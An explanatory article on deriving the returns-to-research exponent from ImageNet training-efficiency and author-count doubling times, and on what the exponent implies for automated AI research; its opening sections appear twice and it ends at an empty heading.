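# Estimating the returns to AI research from computer vision efficiency doubling times

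## What the returns exponent measures and how two growth rates give it

The returns exponent (r) is the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. With an exponent of 1, twice the effort brings twice the efficiency. With an exponent of 2 it brings four times the efficiency, and with an exponent of one half, about 1.4 times. Economists, who usually call this "returns to research effort", have estimated the exponent for computer chips, crop yields and whole economies. Researchers who study artificial intelligence took it up more recently, because its size bears on whether progress would speed up or slow down if AI systems came to do AI research.

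Much of the evidence on the returns to AI research comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test whether a program can name what a picture shows. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network, AlexNet, on 1.28 million of these images, and its success set off the present wave of interest in neural networks. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic needed to adjust a network's internal numbers over many passes through the pictures. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) takes AlexNet's training compute, about 4.7 × 10^17 operations, as its baseline. Later networks matched AlexNet's accuracy with far fewer operations. Training efficiency (A) measures this saving. It is 1 in the starting year, 2 when the same performance takes half the compute, and 4 when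 it takes a quarter.

This is only meaningful if performance is held fixed. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, fixed it at AlexNet's level of 79.1% "top-5" accuracy, meaning that the correct label was among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of pictures. They measured the compute used to train a network, not the compute used to run it.

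Vision suits the purpose because many of its leading networks are public, so outsiders can retrain them and count the operations, and because researchers have reported scores on the same benchmark for more than a decade. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) forecasts what happens after AI takes over AI research. Davidson and Houlden start from the vision estimate because they consider it the best-quality data on the question.

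### The Jones law of motion

Getting from a falling compute requirement to an exponent takes a model of how effort turns into progress. The usual one comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods for fitting such models, write the Jones law of motion as

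(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of efficiency, the change in A per year as a fraction of A. On the right, I is research input, which might be the number of people who publish in a field. The other three symbols are constants.

θ (theta) is a scale factor. It fixes how much progress one unit of input brings when A equals 1, so its value depends on whether one counts authors, dollars or hours. Someone who decided to count authors in pairs would get a different θ and the same exponent.

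β (beta) describes how quickly further improvements get harder to find. With input constant, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). If β is 1, a field that has doubled its efficiency then progresses half as fast with the same staff; if β is 3, an eighth as fast. At zero, past progress makes no difference and a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth indefinitely. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term "fishing-out effect" for a positive β. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives an example from language models: developers gained by removing duplicated text from their training data, and that is a gain they can make only once.

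λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people work at the same time. Doubling the input multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1 they partly duplicate one another's work, or lose time coordinating it. At 0.6, the median value that Davidson and Houlden assume, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

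Other papers write the same law in different notation. Tadepalli and Ord multiply both sides by A, which turns the exponent on A into 1 − β, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) writes φ for 1 − β. Ord also uses r for a different quantity, the total power to which A is raised once AI does the research. Ord's r and the r used here cross 1 together.

### From the law to a ratio of growth rates

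Suppose that efficiency and research input have both been growing at constant exponential rates, the condition that economists call a steady state. Let g_A be the log growth rate of efficiency, meaning the yearly change in the natural logarithm of A, and let g_I be the same for input. If g_A is constant, the left-hand side of the law is constant, and so the right-hand side must be constant too. Its logarithm is

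ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I

Over a year the first term stays put, the second falls by β g_A and the third rises by λ g_I. The sum stands still only if the fall and the rise cancel:

β g_A = λ g_I

Dividing through gives

r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

The returns exponent is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. As efficiency rises, further improvements get harder to find, which lowers the growth rate, while adding researchers raises it. If progress has been steady, these two effects must have balanced. Erdil and colleagues call using this ratio the "naive method" and consider it suitable for back-of-the-envelope estimates, but they warn that it can be badly wrong where growth has been uneven.

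A quantity with log growth rate g doubles every ln 2 / g years, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Put doubling times in place of both growth rates and the ln 2 cancels:

r = (doubling time of research input) / (doubling time of efficiency)

The returns exponent r is higher when efficiency doubles faster or when research input doubles more slowly.

The derivation gives only the ratio λ/β, not the value of either constant. A field with λ = 1 and β = 0.69 would show the same two growth rates as a field with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.345. More years of data don't help much as long as both series keep rising together. In US economic data from 1948 to 2014, Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between productivity and the number of researchers. They calculate that this correlation makes the 67 yearly observations equivalent to about three for distinguishing λ from β.

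### The vision estimate, step by step

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, from a statistical model of published ImageNet results, that the compute needed for a given performance halves every nine months. Nine months is 0.75 years, so

g_A = 0.693 / 0.75 = 0.924 a year

Erdil and colleagues set this against the number of authors who publish on deep learning in computer vision, as a large database of papers records them, and report a growth-rate ratio of 1.45. Working backwards from that ratio gives the growth of the author count:

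g_I = 0.924 / 1.45 ≈ 0.64 a year

The number of authors therefore doubled about every 13 months, and 13 divided by 9 is the published ratio again.

We can check this by counting doublings. From 2012 to 2022, the period of the efficiency estimate, efficiency doubled every nine months, or 13.3 times, and the number of authors doubled every 13 months, or 9.2 times. Efficiency therefore rose roughly 10,000-fold, and the author count rose nearly 600-fold, from a low base because the field was new. Dividing 13.3 by 9.2 gives 1.45, so each doubling of authors went together with a gain in training efficiency of 2^1.45, or about 2.7 times.

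The division can show only that the two series grew together, because it gives a number for any two growing series, whether or not one drives the other. Reading that number as a return to research assumes that the authors produced the gains.

The same calculation can be applied to other parts of AI. Tadepalli divides an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year by a growth rate of 0.86 a year in the staff of leading AI laboratories, and gets 1.07. The 0.92 is pooled from several estimates and is meant to describe how efficiently trained models run. It is almost identical to the efficiency growth rate for vision, so nearly all of the difference between 1.07 and the 1.45 for vision arises because laboratory staff grew faster than the number of vision authors.

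### Why percentages give the wrong answer

Growth is usually reported in percentages, but dividing one percentage by the other gives the wrong exponent. Efficiency that doubles every nine months grows by a factor of 2.52 in a year, a rise of 152%. If the number of authors doubles every 13 months, it grows by a factor of 1.89 in a year, a rise of 89%. Dividing 152 by 89 gives an exponent of 1.7, whereas the correct value for the same data and model is 1.45.

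The trouble is that percentage growth compounds, so the ratio of two percentages depends on the length of time over which one happens to measure them. Logarithms add up instead, and their ratio stays the same over any period:

| Period | Rise in efficiency | Rise in authors | Ratio of percentages | Ratio of log growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 8.01% | 5.46% | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| One year | 152% | 89% | 1.70 | 1.45 |
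| Ten years | about 1,032,000% | about 58,500% | 17.6 | 1.45 |

The error always pushes the answer away from 1, upwards if efficiency grows faster than input and downwards if it grows more slowly. Hernandez and Brown's measurements gave a longer doubling time for efficiency of sixteen months, which Erdil and Besiroglu convert to 68.2% a year. With the same growth in authors, the exponent is 0.76 when calculated from percentages and 0.82 when calculated from logarithms.

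This mistake is easy to make because sources report growth rates in different forms. Tadepalli uses log points. Ho and Whitfill (2025) state in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that their growth rates are in base e, which is the same thing. A figure such as "140% a year" needs converting first. It means growth by a factor of 2.4 each year, so the log growth rate is ln 2.4, or about 0.88.

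### Current effort and cumulative effort

Davidson and Houlden define the exponent a little differently, as the number of times efficiency doubles when *cumulative* research input doubles. They use cumulative input because doubling a field's workforce does not immediately double its efficiency. On their definition, 200 people working for a year count for twice as much as 100 people. The calculation for vision used the number of authors active at a given time, so it may seem to estimate a different quantity.

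Under exponential growth the two questions have the same answer. If input has been growing at the rate g_I for a long time, then all the work done so far adds up to I / g_I, the current yearly input I times the constant 1 / g_I. For vision authors the constant is about 1.6, so all the work in the field's history equals roughly 1.6 years of work at today's level. Because the accumulated work is a constant multiple of yearly input, it also doubles every 13 months, and the ratio is again 1.45.

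The law of motion shows why the accumulated total is the more natural thing to count. Erdil and colleagues rearrange it and integrate between two dates, t₁ and t₂:

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ ∫ I^λ dt

The integral is the sum of all research done between the two dates, discounted for duplication when λ is below 1. In the simplest case, λ is 1 and the starting level of A is negligible, so A^β is proportional to total effort. Doubling total effort then doubles A 1/β times, and 1/β equals r in this case. Current research input and accumulated research no longer grow at the same rate once growth stops being exponential. If a field freezes its hiring, for example, current input stops doubling, but accumulated research and efficiency keep rising.

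### Why the value 1 matters

Up to this point the researchers have been people, and their number has grown for reasons of its own. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article from the research group where the survey's authors worked, considers what happens if AI does all the research while the stock of computers stays fixed. Research input is then the computing stock, c, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI systems use it:

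I = cA

Double the efficiency, and the same machines can run twice as many automated researchers. With cA in place of I, the law of motion becomes

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

Whether progress accelerates now depends on the sign of λ − β. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, r is below 1 and the growth rate falls, so efficiency keeps improving but ever more slowly. If the two are equal, r is 1 and the growth rate is constant. Progress accelerates in the first case because doubling efficiency now also doubles research input, and when r is above 1, that doubling of input produces more than one further doubling of efficiency.

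Davidson and Houlden use the condition to derive how long successive doublings take. In the simple case where research labour is the only input, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.45 and λ = 1, this multiplier is 0.81. If the first doubling took nine months, the next would take 7.3, then 5.9, then 4.7, and the infinite series would total 46.5 months. With the same r but λ = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.90 and the total is more than seven years. With r = 0.8 and λ = 1, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. The exponent r therefore determines whether progress accelerates, and λ strongly affects how abruptly.

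The equation produces an infinite number of doublings in under four years, but Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects this to happen. He takes the singularity as a sign that some process outside the model must take over before that date. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly states that the exponent, r, must eventually drop below 1 as progress runs into computational and physical limits. An r above 1 today therefore describes only the direction in which progress would start to move.

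The threshold of 1 also depends on compute being fixed and on research input rising one for one with A. If machines accumulate as well, the threshold falls. In a textbook growth model that Erdil and colleagues work through, output depends on capital with an exponent α, research input grows with the capital stock, and growth explodes once r + α exceeds 1. If α were a third, the threshold for r would be two thirds. If progress depends on experiments as well as on thought, and compute is fixed, the threshold rises.

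The vision estimate also fits this setup imperfectly. The A in I = cA measures how efficiently finished AI systems run, but the ImageNet data measure how little compute is needed to train a network. Epoch AI warns that the threshold of 1 is therefore not always very significant for the vision result. Ho and Whitfill worry more broadly that Jones wrote the law for economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, while the automated case applies it to inputs that grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. I think 1.45 is best read as an estimate of how vision research responded to more people, and that applying it to self-improving AI requires further assumptions.

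## What the returns exponent measures and how two growth rates give it

The returns exponent (r) is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is 1, doubling the effort doubles efficiency; if r is 2, it quadruples efficiency; and if r is 0.5, it multiplies efficiency by about 1.4. Economists, who usually speak of "returns to research effort", have estimated the exponent for computer chips, crop yields and whole economies. Researchers who study artificial intelligence began using it more recently, because it affects whether progress would speed up or slow down if AI systems came to do AI research themselves.

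Much of the evidence for AI comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used to test whether a program can name what a picture shows. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network, AlexNet, on 1.28 million of these images, and its success set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic needed to adjust a network's internal numbers over many passes through the images. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses AlexNet's training compute, about 4.7 × 10^17 operations, as its baseline. Later networks matched AlexNet's accuracy with far less compute. Training efficiency (A) measures this saving relative to the starting year. It is 1 in that year, 2 when the same performance takes half the compute, and 4 when it takes a quarter.

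This measure is meaningful only if performance stays fixed. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, fixed it at AlexNet's level of 79.1% "top-5" accuracy, meaning that the correct label was among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of pictures. They studied the compute needed to train a network and left aside the compute needed to run it afterwards, a distinction that matters when the exponent is used in arguments about self-improving AI.

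Vision suits the purpose because many leading vision networks are public, so outsiders can retrain them and count the operations. Researchers have also reported scores on the same benchmark for more than a decade. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) forecasts what happens after AI takes over AI research. Davidson and Houlden start from the vision estimate because they consider it the best-quality data on the question.

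### The Jones law of motion

Getting from a falling compute requirement to an exponent takes a model of how effort turns into progress. The usual one comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods for fitting such models, write the Jones law of motion as

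(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of efficiency, the change in A per year as a fraction of A. On the right, I stands for research input, such as the number of people who publish in a field. The other three symbols are constants.

θ (theta) is a scale factor. It fixes how much progress one unit of input brings when A equals 1, so its value depends on whether one counts authors, dollars or hours. Someone who decided to count authors in pairs would get a different θ and the same exponent.

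β (beta) describes how quickly further improvements get harder to find. With input constant, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). If β is 1, a field that has doubled its efficiency then progresses half as fast with the same staff; if β is 3, an eighth as fast. At zero, past progress makes no difference and a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth indefinitely. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term "fishing-out effect" for a positive β. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives an example from language models: developers gained by removing duplicated text from their training data, and that is a gain they can make only once.

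λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people work at the same time. Doubling the input multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1 they partly duplicate one another's work, or lose time coordinating it. At 0.6, the median value that Davidson and Houlden assume, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

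The same law appears elsewhere in other notation. Tadepalli and Ord multiply both sides by A, which turns the exponent on A into 1 − β, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) writes 1 − β as φ. Ord also uses r for the total power of A in the equation once AI does the research. This is a different number from the r used here, although each is above 1 exactly when the other is.

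### From the law to a ratio of growth rates

Suppose that efficiency and research input have both been growing at constant exponential rates, the condition that economists call a steady state. Let g_A be the log growth rate of efficiency, meaning the yearly change in the natural logarithm of A, and let g_I be the same for input. If g_A is constant, the left-hand side of the law is constant, and so the right-hand side must be constant too. Its logarithm is

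ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I

Over a year the first term stays put, the second pulls the sum down by β g_A and the third pushes it up by λ g_I. The sum stands still only if the two cancel:

β g_A = λ g_I

Dividing through gives

r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

So the exponent is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. As efficiency rises, further improvements get harder to find, which slows its growth, while adding researchers speeds it up. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, these two effects must have cancelled out. Erdil and colleagues call this ratio the "naive method" and consider it suitable for back-of-the-envelope estimates, but warn that it can be badly wrong where growth has been uneven.

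A quantity with log growth rate g doubles every ln 2 / g years, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Put doubling times in place of both growth rates and the ln 2 cancels:

r = (doubling time of research input) / (doubling time of efficiency)

The returns exponent r is higher when efficiency doubles faster or when research input doubles more slowly.

The derivation gives only the ratio λ/β, not λ or β separately. A field with λ = 1 and β = 0.69 would have the same two growth rates as a field with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.345. More years of data don't help much if both series keep rising together. Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between productivity and the number of researchers in the US economy from 1948 to 2014. They calculate that this correlation makes 67 yearly observations equivalent to about three for distinguishing λ from β.

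### The vision estimate, step by step

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, from a statistical model of published ImageNet results, that the compute needed for a given performance halves every nine months. Nine months is 0.75 years, so

g_A = 0.693 / 0.75 = 0.924 a year

Erdil and colleagues set this against the number of authors who publish on deep learning in computer vision, as a large database of papers records them, and report a growth-rate ratio of 1.45. Working backwards from that ratio gives the growth of the author count:

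g_I = 0.924 / 1.45 ≈ 0.64 a year

The number of authors therefore doubled about every 13 months, and 13 divided by 9 is the published ratio again.

We can check this by counting doublings. Efficiency doubled every nine months and the author count every 13 months, so over the ten years from 2012 to 2022, the period of the efficiency estimate, efficiency doubled 13.3 times and the author count 9.2 times. Efficiency therefore rose roughly 10,000-fold and the author count nearly 600-fold, from a low base because the field was new. Dividing 13.3 by 9.2 gives 1.45, so each doubling of the author count coincided with a gain in training efficiency of 2^1.45, or about 2.7 times.

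Dividing one growth rate by the other shows only that the two series grew together. It gives a number for any two growing series, whether or not one causes the other to grow, so reading the result as a return to research assumes that the authors produced the gains.

The same calculation works for other parts of AI. Tadepalli uses an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year, which combines four estimates and represents how efficiently trained models run. He divides it by the growth rate of staff at leading AI laboratories, 0.86 a year, and gets 1.07. The numerator is almost the same as for vision, so nearly all of the difference between 1.07 and vision's 1.45 comes from the denominator, because laboratory staff grew faster than the number of vision authors.

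### Why percentages give the wrong answer

Growth is usually reported in percentages, but dividing one annual percentage increase by the other gives the wrong exponent. Efficiency that doubles every nine months grows by a factor of 2.52 in a year, a rise of 152%. If the number of authors doubles every 13 months, it grows by a factor of 1.89 in a year, a rise of 89%. Dividing 152 by 89 gives an exponent of 1.7, but the correct value for the same data and model is 1.45.

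The trouble is that percentage growth compounds, so the ratio of two percentages depends on the length of time over which one happens to measure them. Logarithms add up instead, and their ratio stays the same over any period:

| Period | Rise in efficiency | Rise in authors | Ratio of percentages | Ratio of log growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 8.01% | 5.46% | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| One year | 152% | 89% | 1.70 | 1.45 |
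| Ten years | about 1,032,000% | about 58,500% | 17.6 | 1.45 |

The error always moves the estimated exponent away from 1, upwards if efficiency grows faster than input and downwards if it grows more slowly. Hernandez and Brown measured a longer doubling time for efficiency, sixteen months, which Erdil and Besiroglu convert to 68.2% a year. With the same growth in the number of authors, dividing the percentage growth rates gives 0.76, while dividing the logarithmic rates gives 0.82.

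This mistake is easy to make because sources report growth rates in different forms. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, state that their growth rates are in base e, which makes them log growth rates. Other sources give percentages, which need to be converted first. For example, Tadepalli converts a figure of 140% a year for the headcount of AI laboratories. Growth of 140% multiplies headcount by 2.4, and the natural logarithm of 2.4 is 0.88.

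### Current effort and cumulative effort

Davidson and Houlden define the exponent a little differently, as the number of times efficiency doubles when *cumulative* research input doubles. They use cumulative input because doubling a field's workforce does not immediately double its efficiency. On their definition, 200 people working for a year count as twice the input of 100 people working for a year. The vision ratio uses the number of authors active at a given time, so it may seem to measure something different.

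The two questions have the same answer under exponential growth. If input has grown at the rate g_I for a long time, all the work so far adds up to I / g_I, which is the current yearly input times a constant. For vision authors the constant is about 1.6, so all the work in the field's history equals roughly 1.6 years of work at the latest level. Because accumulated work is a constant multiple of current input, it also doubles every 13 months, and the ratio is again 1.45.

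The law of motion shows why the accumulated total is the more natural thing to count. Erdil and colleagues rearrange it and integrate between two dates, t₁ and t₂:

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ ∫ I^λ dt

The integral is the sum of all research between the two dates, with a discount for duplication when λ is below 1. In the simplest case, λ is 1 and the starting level of A is negligible, so A^β is proportional to total effort. Doubling total effort then doubles A^β, so A doubles 1/β times, which equals r when λ is 1. Current input and total effort no longer grow at the same rate once growth stops being exponential. If a field freezes its hiring, for example, current input stops doubling, but total effort and efficiency keep rising.

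### Why the value 1 matters

In the vision data the researchers are people, and their number grew for reasons of its own. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article from the research group that also produced the survey of estimation methods, considers what happens if AI does all the research while the stock of computers stays fixed. Research input is then the computing stock, c, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI systems use it:

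I = cA

Double the efficiency, and the same machines can run twice as many automated researchers. With cA in place of I, the law of motion becomes

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

The sign of λ − β determines whether the growth rate rises or falls as efficiency improves. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, r is below 1 and the growth rate falls, so efficiency keeps improving but ever more slowly. If the two are equal, r is 1 and the growth rate is constant. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 because each doubling of efficiency now also doubles research input, which brings more than one further doubling of efficiency.

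Davidson and Houlden turn the condition into a rule for how long successive doublings take. In the simple case where research labour is the only input, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.45 and λ = 1, the multiplier is 0.81. If the first doubling took nine months, the next would take 7.3, then 5.9, then 4.7, and the infinite series would take 46.5 months in total. With the same r but λ = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.90 and the total is more than seven years. The exponent r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ strongly affects how abruptly. With r = 0.8 and λ = 1, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last.

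The equation implies an infinite number of doublings in under four years, but Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects that to happen. He treats this singularity as a sign that something outside the model must take over before that date. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says that the exponent must eventually drop below 1 as progress runs into computational and physical limits. An r above 1 today therefore describes only the direction in which progress would start to move.

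The threshold of 1 also depends on compute being fixed and on research input rising one for one with A. If machines accumulate as well, the threshold falls. In a textbook growth model that Erdil and colleagues work through, output depends on capital with an exponent α, research input grows with the capital stock, and growth explodes once r + α exceeds 1. If α were a third, the threshold for r would be two thirds. With fixed compute, the threshold rises if progress depends on experiments as well as on thought.

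The vision estimate does not fit this model perfectly. In I = cA, A is how efficiently finished AI systems run, whereas the ImageNet data measure how much compute it takes to train a network to a given accuracy. For this reason, Epoch AI warns that the threshold of 1 is not always very significant. Ho and Whitfill worry more broadly that Jones wrote the law for economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, while the automated case applies it to inputs that grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The figure of 1.45 is primarily an estimate of how vision research responded to more people, and applying it to self-improving AI takes further assumptions.

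### The US economy as a yardstick

Estimates from other fields help show whether 1.45 is high. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with its results in a wide range of cases and found that ideas were getting harder to find in all of them. One case is total factor productivity in the United States, the output that the economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The paper's central estimate of β for this case is about 3.1, assuming λ is 1, which makes r about 0.32. Doubling research effort then raises productivity by about a quarter.

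The ratio of growth rates gives a similar value. Erdil and colleagues report that productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15% between 1948 and 2014, a ratio of 0.27. Logarithmic growth rates give 0.28, because they differ little from percentages at rates this low. When they fitted the law of motion to the full series, they got about 0.25. The same fit gave only weak evidence that research input drives productivity, since a link at least as strong would appear by chance about 13% of the time even if researchers had no effect. Using 0.32 as a benchmark therefore requires other grounds for believing that research input drives productivity.

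The exponent also depends on which quantity one calls efficiency, which complicates the comparison with vision. If Erdil and colleagues had tracked the square root of A, each doubling of A would have counted as half a doubling, and the vision exponent would be about 0.73. The gap between 0.32 and 1.45 reflects how much extra effort each field needed to keep its own measure doubling. It does not mean that vision researchers are four or five times as productive as other researchers, because national productivity and the training compute of an image classifier share no common scale.

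Computer chips, a third case from Bloom and colleagues, offer a comparison for vision and US productivity. Doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled a little over four times while density doubled about twenty times, which puts r near 5. Ideas got harder to find in chips too, but each doubling of density required only about 15% more researchers. By comparison, each doubling of training efficiency in vision came with about 60% more authors, and a doubling of US productivity, at an exponent of 0.32, takes more than eight times the research effort.

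## The efficiency series: how the nine-month and sixteen-month figures were measured

The vision exponent is above 1 using Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate that efficiency doubles every nine months, and below 1 using Hernandez and Brown's estimate of sixteen months. The two studies used very different methods.

### Retraining networks up to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown compared about fifteen image networks from 2012 to 2019, mostly using the versions that come with PyTorch, a free software library for building neural networks. They trained nearly all of them from scratch on the same 1.28 million pictures and noted when each first matched AlexNet's accuracy. For EfficientNet, the newest, they used its developers' figures. The compute a network needs is the number of operations per picture, times the number of pictures, times the number of epochs, or passes through all the training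 pictures. The number of pictures is the same for every network, so it cancels out of the comparison.

These networks held the efficiency record at some point:

| Network | Year | Epochs to match AlexNet | Billion operations per picture | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
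| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

Over a whole training run, AlexNet needed 69.3 billion operations for each picture in the collection (90 passes × 0.77 billion operations), about 44 times as many as EfficientNet's 1.56 billion (4 × 0.39 billion). Networks reduced training computation in different ways. GoogLeNet does more than twice as much work per picture as AlexNet in each pass but needs far fewer passes, while ShuffleNet needs more passes than GoogLeNet but very little computation in each.

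ResNet-50, a widely used design from 2015, never held the record. It takes 8 × 3.86 = 30.9 billion operations per picture to match AlexNet, an efficiency gain of only 2.2 times, because it is larger than such an easy target requires. When Hernandez and Brown shrank it, its efficiency at that target rose by a further factor of 2.1. The full-sized ResNet-50 reaches 92.9% top-5 accuracy, far above AlexNet's 79.1%, but the extra accuracy does not affect its efficiency figure, which counts only the operations needed to match AlexNet.

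The gain is sensitive to details of the procedure. Under the standard settings, many networks matched AlexNet's accuracy at epoch 31, when the training program cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) by a factor of ten. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. If its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. EfficientNet needed so few epochs that one more would have lowered the gain to 36-fold.

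The doubling time varies less than the gain because it depends on the gain's logarithm. A 44-fold gain is log₂ 44 = 5.46 doublings. Over seven years, or 84 months, that is one doubling every 15.4 months. A 30-fold gain over the same period would give a doubling time of 17.1 months.

Hernandez and Brown report 16 months rather than 15.4 and do not explain the difference. The start date may account for it. OpenAI's data file for the study, *AI and Efficiency*, dates EfficientNet to 28 May 2019. Counting from the first day of 2012 gives a doubling time of 16.3 months, and counting from the last day of that year gives 14.1. One table in the paper lists the period as six years, which would give 13.2 months. All of these doubling times keep r below 1 if the number of authors grew as before, though 13.2 months only barely does.

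Hernandez and Brown also checked whether the rate depends on the accuracy level they had chosen. At ResNet-50's level, they found that efficiency rose tenfold in about four years, doubling every 17 months. This is close to the first result but is based on only two networks. They also measured efficiency in running a trained network. The compute needed fell 18-fold in five years at AlexNet's level and tenfold in three and a half years at ResNet-50's, which means efficiency doubled every 15 and 13 months respectively. They warn that they had far fewer data points for running networks than for training them.

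### Fitting a curve to 124 published networks

Erdil and Besiroglu gathered 124 networks, at most three from any one paper, and used the accuracy reported in each original paper rather than retraining the networks. They left out later re-implementations, whose results they considered unreliable, and networks found by automated architecture search. Most papers did not state how much compute they had used, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it from either the network's structure and the number of training passes or the training time on graphics chips. When they used chip time, they often had to assume that the hardware ran at 30% of its peak speed.

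Leaving aside random noise, their model is

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(data)

P is top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the network's best guess is right. C is effective compute and D is effective data. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts each to a number between 0 and 1. Because the two numbers are multiplied, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy however plentiful the other is. Compute and data are measured in multiples of what AlexNet used, so for AlexNet both logarithms are zero and the predicted accuracy depends only on the fitted constants. The prediction is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856, or 61%, compared with AlexNet's actual accuracy of about 63%.

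The rate of progress comes from two of the coefficients. Each year adds α_year = 0.159 to C at a fixed compute budget, and each unit of ln(compute) adds α_compute = 0.154. A developer can therefore keep C constant while ln(compute) falls by 0.159/0.154 = 1.03 a year, so the required compute halves every 0.693/1.03 = 0.67 years, or 8.1 months. Erdil and Besiroglu report 8.95 months, which they round to nine. They bootstrapped this figure, refitting the model to many random resamples of the data and averaging the halving times. A few resamples with very slow progress are enough to raise such an average.

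They also report the ratio of the two coefficients as 100.96% a year. This is a log growth rate of about 1.01, so efficiency rises 2.7-fold in a year rather than doubling.

The model also separates compute-augmenting progress, which makes a given amount of compute go further, from data-augmenting progress, which does the same for images. It estimated data-augmenting progress at about 38% a year, with an interval from −47% to 134%, so it may have been zero. Erdil and Besiroglu then used Shapley values to divide the rise in accuracy between pairs of well-known networks among its causes. This method averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. Compute-augmenting progress explained between four and eleven times as much of the rise as data-augmenting progress. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), a summary of the paper, attributes roughly 45% of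 all progress in image classification to better algorithms, 45% to more compute and 10% to more data. The exponent of 1.45 uses only the compute-augmenting rate.

### Where the interval of 4 to 25 months comes from

The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months, equivalent to log growth rates of 2.3 and 0.33 a year respectively. If the growth rate of authors were unchanged, r would range from about 0.5 to 3.7.

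Much of the interval's width arises because the halving time is a ratio whose denominator, α_year, is uncertain. The interval for α_year is 0.028 to 0.212. With α_compute held at its central value, those endpoints give halving times of 46 and 6 months respectively. The halving time rises steeply as α_year approaches zero, so its interval stretches much further above nine months than below.

The data constrain α_year only weakly. Newer networks tended to use more compute, so it is hard to tell how much of their higher accuracy came from newer methods and how much from the extra compute. Most of the 124 networks also date from the later years. Erdil and Besiroglu found that very different sets of coefficients fitted the data almost equally well, and in 2% to 5% of resamples the best fit switched from one set to another. To keep the coefficients for data reasonable, they had to add prior assumptions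 that pull every coefficient towards zero.

They give an interval of 25% to 215% for the yearly rate, which converts to halving times of about 4 to 34 months. The width of this interval is itself uncertain because they used only 100 resamples for the coefficients, so two or three draws determine each end of a 95% interval. The model also assumes that progress ran at a constant rate, and they say they cannot tell from their data whether it did.

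### Why the two figures differ

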